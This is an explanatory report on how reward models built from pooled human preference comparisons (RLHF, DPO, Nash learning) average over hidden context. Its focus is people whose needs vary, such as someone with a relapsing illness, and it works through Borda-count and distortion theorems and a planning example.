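# How aggregated preference training treats people whose needs vary over time

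## How judgements from many people and occasions become one reward

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs trained on a vast body of text to continue a given text with words likely to follow. After this first stage of training, a model may answer a question or may just add more text to it. Developers turn the model into an assistant in a second stage, post-training, which relies partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these judgements, fit a scoring function to them, and train the model to produce answers that score well.

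Developers commonly pool judgements from many people, each judging on many occasions, and fit a single score to them all without recording who made each judgement or what condition that person was in. Researchers disagree about how well this serves people whose needs vary over time. Someone with a relapsing illness may want thorough, ambitious help in most weeks and something very small in a bad one. Someone with an irregular income has comfortable months and weeks with no money. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly the training averages over, which depends on the details of each step.

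### From choices to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) describes the process in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model.

To collect preference data, a developer shows a worker a prompt and two answers, and the worker picks the better one. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and many requests have no correct answer to check against. Lambert, for example, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and there is no answer key to settle which poem is better. The developer keeps the worker's judgement only as a line of data containing the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer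 $y_r$.

The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small added layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To fit it, developers assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

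where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices in the data become as probable as possible under this formula. In practice developers minimise the average, over all the comparisons they hold, of the loss

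$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen answer already scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds a loss of about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the next update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's.

That average pools the judgements. Suppose the data contains a hundred comparisons of the same two answers, and 70 favour the first. The loss for this pair is lowest when the formula gives a probability of 0.7, which requires a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if 70 people always preferred the first answer and 30 always preferred the second, or if all hundred preferred the first on seven days in ten and the second on the other three. The Bradley–Terry model represents neither case, because it treats every split as noise around one shared scale of quality.

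### Training against the score

In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. A reward model is only a proxy, though, and a language model trained hard enough against it can end up writing text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the objective, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers) that maximises

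$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

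This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in the form

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The choice of $\beta$ matters a good deal to anyone whose judgement is in the minority. Suppose the starting model produces two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.85, as in the example above. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model favours the higher-reward answer by 7 to 3, the same split as in the data. With $\beta = 0.1$, it favours that answer by nearly 4,800 to 1. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but a modest majority among the judgements can still lead to near-uniform behaviour.

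Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative from 2023, uses no separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution gives the reward of an answer as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the constant cancels, and developers can put the expression into the loss and fit the language model directly to the pairs. DPO changes very little about how training treats people whose needs vary over time, because it uses the same pooled pairs.

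### Human ratings, AI feedback and rubrics in 2026

These steps alone do not produce a leading assistant. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether mathematics or code is correct. Preference training mostly shapes style and the subtler qualities of an answer that are hard to quantify. It still plays a large part in the conversations this report covers, because no program can check whether a plan for the week suits a person who is ill.

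Some judgements now come from AI feedback, in which another language model picks the better answer. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one AI comparison costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but systematically biased. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a version called constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between answers according to a written principle. A more recent practice is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a single prompt, and have a model grade answers against it. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten criteria range from hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) to looser principles such as clarity.

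A rubric of this kind replaces many people's choices with one list, which removes disagreement among raters from the reward. It can account for the condition of the person asking only if her prompt mentions it or whoever wrote the rubric thought of it.

Developers' documents confirm that human judgements are still used in training but give little idea of how much they count. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks and says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) states the same goal for the Claude 5.5 models and includes user feedback among the possible training data. In a July summary of training data under European Union rules, Google (2026) names human-preference data as part of post-training for its Gemini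 models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user conversations with its products, subject to opt-outs, as well as synthetic data and tasks created by experienced professionals, but has no separate entry for preference comparisons. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in its grading during reinforcement learning. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of a current assistant's behaviour comes from pooled human choices.

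### Hidden context and three averages

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls what the pooled data leaves out "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not part of the reward model's input. For example, annotators' preferences might depend on the day of the week or the month of the year, while the reward model ignores the date. The same problem arises for people whose needs vary over time when a flare of pain affects their judgement but is not part of the input.

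Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an answer $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is hidden context, such as the annotator's identity, her instructions, a lapse of attention or the date. The reward model has to output one number for $a$ whatever $z$ was, so fitting it aggregates over $z$. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of work that joins machine learning to voting theory, describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, which developers adopt whether or not they intend to. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rule for the Bradley–Terry loss is the Borda count, which ranks an option by its average rate of winning against the others.

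Context is hidden only when it is missing from the reward model's input. If a user writes that she has relapsed and can barely get out of bed, her condition is in the prompt, and the model can score the two answers accordingly.

Discussions of pooling often conflate three averages. The average over people combines the judgements of annotators who differ from one another, and most research on diverse preferences concerns this one. The average over occasions combines one person's judgements from good weeks and bad ones, and it remains even in a reward model fitted to her choices alone. Personalising an assistant may therefore remove all the disagreement between people without making the reward reflect her bad weeks any better. The average over test cases comes after training, when developers score a model on a set of examples and report the mean. It affects what developers notice, though it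 does not by itself change the model. If 20 of 1,000 test cases involve someone in a relapse, and the success rate on those 20 falls from 90% to 40%, the overall score drops by only one percentage point.

Averaging a person's judgements across occasions can be reasonable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should decide by a weighted aggregate of what her past, present and future selves value. But a person can think about and defend the weights in Pettigrew's account, whereas pooled preference training weights each state by how often people happened to be in it when they gave their judgements.

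### Needs, states and episodes

A need here is what would help a person on a given occasion. A preference is what she favours or rates highly, which may not be what would help her. Preference data often comes from crowd workers who compare answers to a stranger's request, so it records their views of what would suit someone else. Lambert notes that how the options are displayed also influences what people choose, and that preferences can shift as a worker labels many examples in a row, although the fitting procedure assumes that the judgements are independent.

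A trait is something stable about a person across occasions, such as having a relapsing illness. A state is the person's condition on one occasion, such as being in a relapse. The distinction matters for anything an assistant stores about a user, because a note that she has the illness can stay accurate without indicating which kind of answer she needs on a given day.

An episodic need appears in some states, goes away and comes back, while drift is lasting change. Tomašev and colleagues simulate a society in which people's values have to fit conditions that change through a slow random walk and occasional large shocks. Both are drift, even the sudden shocks, because nothing in the simulation tends to pull conditions back to where they were.

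Old data should be discounted when a user's needs drift, but kept when they recur in episodes. Each simulated assistant keeps a model of its user's values, and each update moves that model a fixed fraction of the way towards the user's current values. If that fraction is a fifth, an observation from ten updates ago counts about a tenth as much as the newest. This is sensible for drift, because the old observation is out of date. But for a woman whose last relapse was ten updates ago, the same rule gives little weight to the best evidence about what she will need in the next one.

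### A planning example

This invented case has only one user, so the only averaging is over occasions. She regularly asks an assistant to help her plan her week, always in the same words. It can reply with a full plan (A) or just the next step (B). On 90% of occasions she is in her ordinary state, and A is worth 0.6 to her and B 0.55. On the other 10% she is in an episode, such as a flare of a chronic illness. She can then manage one step but cannot carry out any of a full plan, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. These values measure how well each answer meets her need, on a scale meant to be the same in both states.

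| | Ordinary state (90%) | Episode (10%) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full plan | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| B: one step | 0.55 | 1 | 0.595 |

All other users are like her, so pooling does not average over any disagreement between people. Her state is hidden context, because her request reads the same in a good week and a bad one. The mean utility of A is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.54$, and the mean utility of B is $0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.595$. If the assistant had to give her the same kind of answer every time, B, the single step, would help her slightly more on average.

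## The view that pooling overrides rare needs

In the planning example, pooled preference training favors the answer that serves the woman worse on average. In ordinary weeks, which make up 90% of occasions, the full plan (A) is worth 0.05 more to her than the single step (B). In an episode, B is worth 1 more than A, so B has the higher mean utility, 0.595 against 0.54. But if she always picks whichever answer is worth more at the time, A wins 90% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores about 2.20 points higher than B ($\log(0.9/0.1) = \log 9$). Her choices don't record how much more one answer is worth than the other.

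Training against the score then widens A's lead. If the starting model produces both answers equally often and the penalty for moving away from it has a weight of 1, the trained model favours A by 9 to 1. With a weight of 0.1, it favours A by about 3.5 billion to 1, so she gets a full plan in every relapse. The result doesn't depend much on the 10% figure. B is the better single answer once episodes make up more than about 4.8% of occasions, but noise-free pooling keeps selecting A until they make up half.

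People who hold this view think pooling normally lets a common, mild preference override a rare, urgent need. Their strongest support is a theorem about what the fitted score measures.

### Average rank instead of average value

This is the Borda count theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons that answer $a$ wins against answer $b$, averaged over the hidden context. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate over the whole set of answers $\mathcal{A}$:

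$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

They proved that the fitted reward ranks $a$ above $b$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$, assuming unlimited comparisons spread evenly over the pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to training, give a short version of the argument. Nudging up the score of one answer changes the loss at a rate proportional to that answer's predicted win rate minus its actual win rate, averaged over its opponents. At the minimum this difference must be zero, so for every answer

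$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big),$$

where an answer ties with itself. The right-hand side is the same function of $r(a)$ whichever answer $a$ is, and it always rises as $r(a)$ rises. A higher Borda count therefore goes with a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early users assumed that one shared scale really did generate the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues dropped that assumption.

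The natural alternative is expected utility, the average of $u(a,z)$ over the hidden context $z$. A developer could get it by asking raters for numerical values and fitting the reward to those by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how the two differ with the identity

$$BC(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big],$$

where $F_z(v)$ is the share of answers worth no more than $v$ in context $z$. Expected utility averages what an answer is worth in each context, and the Borda count averages where it ranks. In an episode A ranks below B whether it is worth 0.99 or nothing.

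Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the difference between expected utility and average win rate in a small simulation. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth $a$, while an option at or above 0.8 is worth $2a$ half the time and nothing the other half. Expected utility is therefore $a$ for every option, and the best option is 1. But an option just under 0.8 has an average win rate of about 0.9, while one just over 0.8 has a win rate of about 0.45, because half the time it is worth nothing and loses to nearly every other option. The scores produced by ordinary preference learning closely followed the win rates and departed from expected utility.

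Their best-known example is hypothetical. A company builds an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. Most users get a marginally better service, but poorer students lose advice they rely on to plan how to pay for college. Expected utility would favour keeping the information. The theorem covers both this example, which averages over people, and the planning example, which averages over occasions.

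The Borda count matches majority rule when there are two answers, but it can depart from it when there are more. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) describe five people choosing among colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins with a Borda score of 7 against 6 because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the old complaint that it rewards bland options.

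The same feature can favor a rare need by accident. Suppose the developer also compares A and B with nine other short replies. The woman always ranks these below B, and during an episode she ranks them above A. A still wins 90% of its comparisons. B loses to A 90% of the time but always beats the other nine, so its average win rate is 91% and it ranks first, even though her needs have not changed. The theorem therefore implies that the outcome can depend on which other answers happened to be in the pool, not that the rare state always loses.

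Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters asked to pick the more helpful answer and half from raters asked to pick the less harmful one. The reward model never saw which instruction a rater had received, so the instruction was hidden context. They then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a model into giving harmful help. A model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer on 52.4% of these prompts, and one trained on the harmlessness half did so on 3.7%. A model trained on all the data preferred it on 25.1%. That model agreed with raters about helpfulness on 68.2% of ordinary comparisons, against 72.6% for the helpfulness-only model. Pooling therefore made the model worse on each measure than the model trained specifically for it. But the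 result was a compromise, and the two halves were equal in size, so the experiment is better evidence that hidden context matters than that pooling overrides rare contexts.

### What noise lets through

Real choices are noisy, and the noise lets the data carry some information about how strong a preference is. Suppose a person picks A over B with probability $\sigma(\beta \times \text{utility gap})$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably their choices follow what the answers are worth to them. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective, which uses the same letter.) A large gap then produces a more lopsided split between A and B than a small one.

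| Reliability of choices | Picks A in an ordinary week | Picks B in an episode | A's share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 56.2% | 99.3% | 50.7% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 51.2% | 73.1% | 48.8% |

Pooling still ranks A first at $\beta = 5$, but at $\beta = 1$ it ranks B first, as mean utility does. The ranking switches at about $\beta = 4.35$. When utility gaps are small, $\sigma$ is close to a straight line, so the average choice probability tracks the average gap. When gaps are large, $\sigma$ flattens out, so a stronger need for B barely raises the probability that she chooses it, which can't exceed 100%.

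The rescue at $\beta = 1$ depends on her picking the useless full plan on 27% of the occasions when she is too ill to carry out any of it, and it isn't obvious that people err that often about something that matters so much to them. However, the failure at $\beta = 5$ is much milder than the noise-free one. A leads by only 0.027 points, and even with a penalty weight of 0.1 the trained model would produce the full plan only about 57% of the time.

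This depends on the developer keeping the noise in people's judgements. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several judgements of each pair, then keep only the majority choice as the label. With enough judgements per pair, a split of 50.7 to 49.3 in favour of A produces labels that all favour A.

Even unlimited comparisons can't fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any fixed method of turning pooled comparisons into scores wrongly ranks the expected utilities of some population. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between people who feel strongly in opposite directions. They add that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such cases apart, under mild conditions, and that the time a rater takes to choose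 carries some information about how strong the preference is. To use two comparisons, the developer has to record that they came from the same person. For episodes, the developer would have to record that they came from the same state.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify how much pooling can reduce average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and makes noisy choices of the kind just described, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. The method receives only the pooled comparisons. Its distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best possible average utility for every population.

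They first show that every method loses something, using a population that looks a lot like the planning example taken to an extreme. A small share $q$ of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at some tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Now choose $q$ so that the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons:

$$q\big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big) = (1-q)\big(\sigma(\beta\varepsilon) - \tfrac12\big) \approx (1-q)\,\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{4}.$$

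Every pair of answers now splits evenly, so the data gives no hint which answer is special, and among many answers a guess will nearly always miss it. Yet the special answer has an average utility of $q$ and the others have $(1-q)\varepsilon$. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\,\varepsilon} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

and no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this. The factor is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. The bound covers every method when each user supplies a single comparison. When users supply more, it still covers any method that gives little probability to an answer which loses to every other head to head, and RLHF is such a method.

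Gölz and colleagues suggest a realistic value of $\beta$ by supposing that a person picks her least preferred answer over her favourite 1% of the time. $\beta$ is then about 4.60, and the unavoidable factor is 2.34. This $\beta$ is just above the point at which pooling switches to A in the planning example. They call 2.34 a quite reasonable guarantee for a worst case, and typical losses may be far smaller. In the planning example, always serving A loses a factor of only 1.10.

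RLHF's distortion is higher than the unavoidable minimum. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, it is at most the square of that minimum, about 5.5 at $\beta = 4.60$, and for large $\beta$ it is at least roughly $\beta$, twice the minimum. When the trained model has to stay within a fixed distance of the starting model, distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. If the developer's choices of the two answers in a pair are correlated, distortion has no upper limit. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this theoretical model.

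In the case behind the exponential result, a rare need overrides everyone else's. This is the opposite of what the view predicts, although the result itself sounds like the strongest evidence yet for it. The case has three answers. The majority values $c$ at 1, $a$ at $1/\beta$ and $b$ at 0, while a tiny minority values $b$ at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all comparisons pit $a$ or $b$ against $c$, and both usually lose, but $b$ wins slightly more often than $a$ because of the minority's firm support. The starting model hardly ever produces $c$, and training can't move it far enough to change that. This in effect leaves only $a$ and $b$, and the trained model produces $b$. At $\beta = 4.60$, a minority of 4% is enough to cause this, even though $a$ would have been worth about five times as much as $b$ on average.

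The literature sometimes states the conclusion more firmly than this allows. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, list the down-weighting of minority groups among the undesirable properties that recent work has shown RLHF to have, and cite seven papers, including those by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Gölz and colleagues. What the theorems in those two papers establish is that pooling can lose a great deal of average utility. Sometimes a minority bears the loss and sometimes the majority does. (Oko and colleagues published a reply to the distortion results in 2026, which belongs to the case for pooled training.)

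Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the unavoidable minimum distortion. This method drops the single score and treats training as a game between two models, in which each is trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is an equilibrium, a model whose answers people prefer at least as often as those of any rival. The result holds whatever the starting model, however far training may move from it, and whichever pairs of answers are compared.

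This improves on RLHF, but it does little for the woman in the planning example. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule spreads probability over several answers when majority preferences form a cycle, but gives all of it to an answer that beats each of the others by a majority. If choices are noise-free, A is such an answer, so during an episode Nash learning would serve her exactly as badly as RLHF does, despite its good guarantee for the average.

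### Frequency in the data

A separate argument for the view concerns frequency alone. Training moves a model's parameters against the gradient, which is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest. If a share $\pi$ of the examples come from a rare kind of case, the gradient of the average is

$$(1-\pi)\,g_{\text{common}} + \pi\, g_{\text{rare}},$$

where each $g$ is the mean gradient for that kind of case. Halve the frequency of the rare cases and their pull halves too, however much is at stake in them.

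Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) make this argument about medical prediction in *The Average Patient Fallacy*. They open with a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a short course of an antibiotic for acne, an exceedingly rare reaction. The hospital's early-warning system had learned mostly from lung failure caused by sepsis, pneumonia and injury, and it never raised an alert. Their second example is lung cancer, where 10 to 15% of Western patients with the most common type have a particular mutation. About 70% of patients with the mutation respond to a drug that helps around 10% of unselected patients. They argue that a model fitted to the whole population dilutes that signal.

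Azhir and colleagues go further, claiming that the pull of rare cases is at most $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times that of common ones. They don't prove this, and it isn't true in general, because a model's errors are largest on the cases it fits worst. The planning example is a counterexample. When A leads by 2.20 points, each ordinary comparison pushes the gap up with a force of 0.1, and each episode pushes it down with a force of 0.9. Weighted by frequency, the two pulls are equal, since $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times 0.9$. Frequency determines where the balance settles, but rare cases still affect it.

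The weak influence of rare examples on training keeps a model from learning them only if other examples push it the other way. If episodes look different from ordinary weeks in the data and the model is flexible enough to tell them apart, even a weak influence will eventually teach it to get them right. Frequency still matters when training stops early, when there are too few rare examples to learn from, or when the model applies what it learned from common cases to rare ones. Azhir and colleagues write about models that learn from labelled examples and say only that they expect similar biases in reinforcement learning.

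In *We Count*, Jutta Treviranus, who works on inclusive design, describes an example of this from 2015. She tested models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections, using the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. All of them would have driven on and hit her friend. The developers asked Treviranus to come back once the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she retested them, they produced the same result with greater confidence, because nearly everyone in the new data moved forwards. Her friend's movement was in plain view, so the failure didn't come from hidden context. This is one person's account of models more than ten years old, and it involves no preference data, but it shows why more data need not help when the extra examples repeat the common pattern.

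In her later University Affairs essay, *The tyranny of the average*, Treviranus connects the story to a general picture of human needs. For decades she has asked people what they need to thrive and plotted the answers. About 80% of the points fall in the central fifth of the space, while the other 20% are scattered over the rest, far from the centre and from one another. On this picture, the people at the edge don't form a second cluster that a developer could find and serve. Episodic needs complicate this further, since the same person may be near the centre in most weeks and far from it in a few.

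### Who supplies the judgements

The planning example has so far assumed that episodes appear in the data as often as they do in life. That seems optimistic, because rating answers takes effort and a person who can barely get out of bed is unlikely to do it. Suppose she is a fifth as likely to give a judgement in an episode as in an ordinary week. Episodes then make up 2.2% of her comparisons instead of 10%, and with noise-free choices A leads by $\log 45$, or about 3.8 points.

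Noise no longer helps either, since A now wins 50.7% of the comparisons even at $\beta = 1$. A has the higher mean utility in data with so few episodes, so even a method that estimated the average perfectly from that data would pick the wrong answer for her actual life. The theorems don't cover this case, because Gölz and colleagues draw their raters from the same population that the model will serve.

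In practice, the size of the effect depends on how developers recruit raters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) contrasts preference data from a few thousand participants with models that serve billions. Gârbacea adds that current datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western, educated people. But even a panel that perfectly represented the population's traits could do all its rating on good days and so miss the needs its members have on bad ones.

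A rater's own condition may also matter less than whether they can picture what the asker needs, since crowd workers mostly judge strangers' requests. A healthy rater who reads that the asker has relapsed may well choose a response that offers a single step, and an ill rater may choose a full plan for a stranger who sounds fine. Feedback that users give on their own conversations reflects their actual state more closely, if they give any during an episode.

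### The average user

Gârbacea makes the broadest case against pooling, in a position paper that reports no new measurements. She mainly argues that a single reward suits a hypothetical average user whose preferences don't closely match those of any real person. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled ratings will be direct and serve the 40% poorly. A user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and style will be served poorly on all three.

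Gârbacea applies the same reasoning to a single person's changing needs. Someone under time pressure or stress, or facing a serious decision, may want a different kind of answer than when casually exploring a subject, and she argues that no static model of preferences can capture this. She draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules, to support the claim that no way of combining preferences is neutral, but grants that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF.

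Her argument treats two different failures as one. In the 60–40 example, the majority gets what it wants and the minority doesn't, while in the shoe-size image everyone gets a compromise that suits nobody. Pooling can produce either, depending on which answers are available and how people rank them. But only the first occurs in the planning example, because the trained model suits the woman well in nine weeks out of ten and badly in the tenth. The case for rare needs therefore requires only that a model that suits most people most of the time can still fail when failure does the most harm. The claim that pooled models fit no one is stronger than that, and probably less accurate.

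Gârbacea cites one measurement of blandness, in which people wrote nearly 70% more neutral essays on contested questions after prolonged use of language models. She takes this to suggest that pooled training suppresses variety of opinion. It might, but developers also deliberately train models to be even-handed on such questions, and we can't separate the two causes from this figure alone.

She anticipates the objection that most users are satisfied. She answers that satisfaction figures hide variation, and that people who have only used a pooled model have nothing to compare it with. That is fair, but it doesn't show how many people are badly served or how badly. Her remedy is to learn each person's preferences separately.

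### What the reward model can see

The argument that pooling overrides rare needs is incomplete, because the theorems about pooling concern disagreement among judgements that reach the reward model as the same input. A request that mentions the relapse is a different prompt, with its own scores and Borda count, so a capable reward model can rank B first for that prompt and A first in a good week. Gölz and colleagues analyse a single prompt to keep the mathematics tractable, and set aside how a model generalises from one prompt to another.

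In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show how much a system can gain from some context. Their simplest case has two equally common types of user who prefer opposite answers, each valuing the preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed way of answering, even a random mixture, gives an average utility of one half, while a system that can identify each user's type gives 1.

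They also give an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user. Given enough data, it matches Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound within each of many overlapping groups at once, whereas Nash learning offers that guarantee only for the population as a whole. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and simulated training comparisons, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the new algorithm and 1.28 under Nash learning. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, distortion within that group can come close to 1. Episodes fit this condition fairly well, because people who can manage only one step largely agree about what they need.

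The improvement requires someone to name the groups before training, and the system must be able to tell, both in training and in use, which groups a user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the old worst case returns in full when the visible context carries no information about what people need. The context they have in mind is custom instructions, settings and stored memory, which tend to record traits. For example, a note that a user has a relapsing illness puts her in a group whose members mostly want the full plan. Treviranus observes that the only thing people with disabilities have in common in data is their distance from the average, which makes it hard to list the groups in advance.

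Putting the state in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the reward model will use it. The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that in simple models of this kind, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other, because the comparisons that dominate the data determine the shared parameters. So a woman who says plainly that she is ill may still get the full plan if few of the training prompts resembled hers. This would be a failure to generalise rather than a clash between hidden states, so more examples of people describing a relapse could correct it. But if she sends her usual request without mentioning the relapse, more examples of that request will only make the reward model more likely to rank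 A higher.

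## The view that pooled training is adequate

Some researchers think that one reward fitted to everyone's judgements can serve users well enough. They draw on several lines of work, including papers that criticise current RLHF practice. They mainly argue that the worst theoretical losses come from a fixable problem with the data, that an average is the right target when one model must serve everyone, and that a user whose needs have changed can say so in her request.

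### Where the exponential loss comes from

The exponential loss that Gölz and colleagues found needs an unusual setup, in which nearly every comparison includes an answer that the starting model hardly ever produces. They left open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author with the first paper. They conclude that exponential loss results from a mismatch between two distributions over answers and is not a basic property of RLHF.

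One distribution, $\mu$, gives how often each answer turns up in the comparisons. The other, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives how often the starting model produces it. Let $B$ be a cap on the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Oko and colleagues prove that, for a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of RLHF is

$$\tilde{\Theta}(\beta B),$$

which means that it grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from constants and slower-growing logarithmic factors. Here $\beta$ is again the reliability of people's choices. Since $B$ is a logarithm, even a large mismatch does limited damage. If no answer is more than a hundred times as common in one distribution as in the other, $B$ is about 4.6. If the limit is a million times, $B$ is 13.8, and the guarantee is only three times weaker.

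When the two distributions match, distortion is of order $\beta$, and no method can guarantee slower growth. Brodkey and colleagues state this result for a developer who draws both answers in each pair independently from the starting model, has unlimited comparisons, and clips the fitted rewards (cuts off extreme scores before training the language model against them). They also note that the result matches Nash learning in how fast distortion grows, but not in the exact factor. A developer can't tell from this guarantee alone whether RLHF loses a factor of 3 or 10 at a realistic $\beta$.

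Real training departs from these conditions in at least two ways. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that as a model moves away from its starting point, its answers become less like those the reward model was fitted on, and the reward model's scores become biased. The assumption of unlimited comparisons rules out this mismatch between the compared answers and the trained model's later output. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is also less standard than the theory implies. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped it, and newer forms of regularisation instead limit drift from the distribution that produced the training samples. Those models learn largely from automatic checks, so this is only indirect evidence about preference training. Dropping the penalty wouldn't bring back the exponential loss, because Gölz and colleagues' bound without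 a penalty is much lower.

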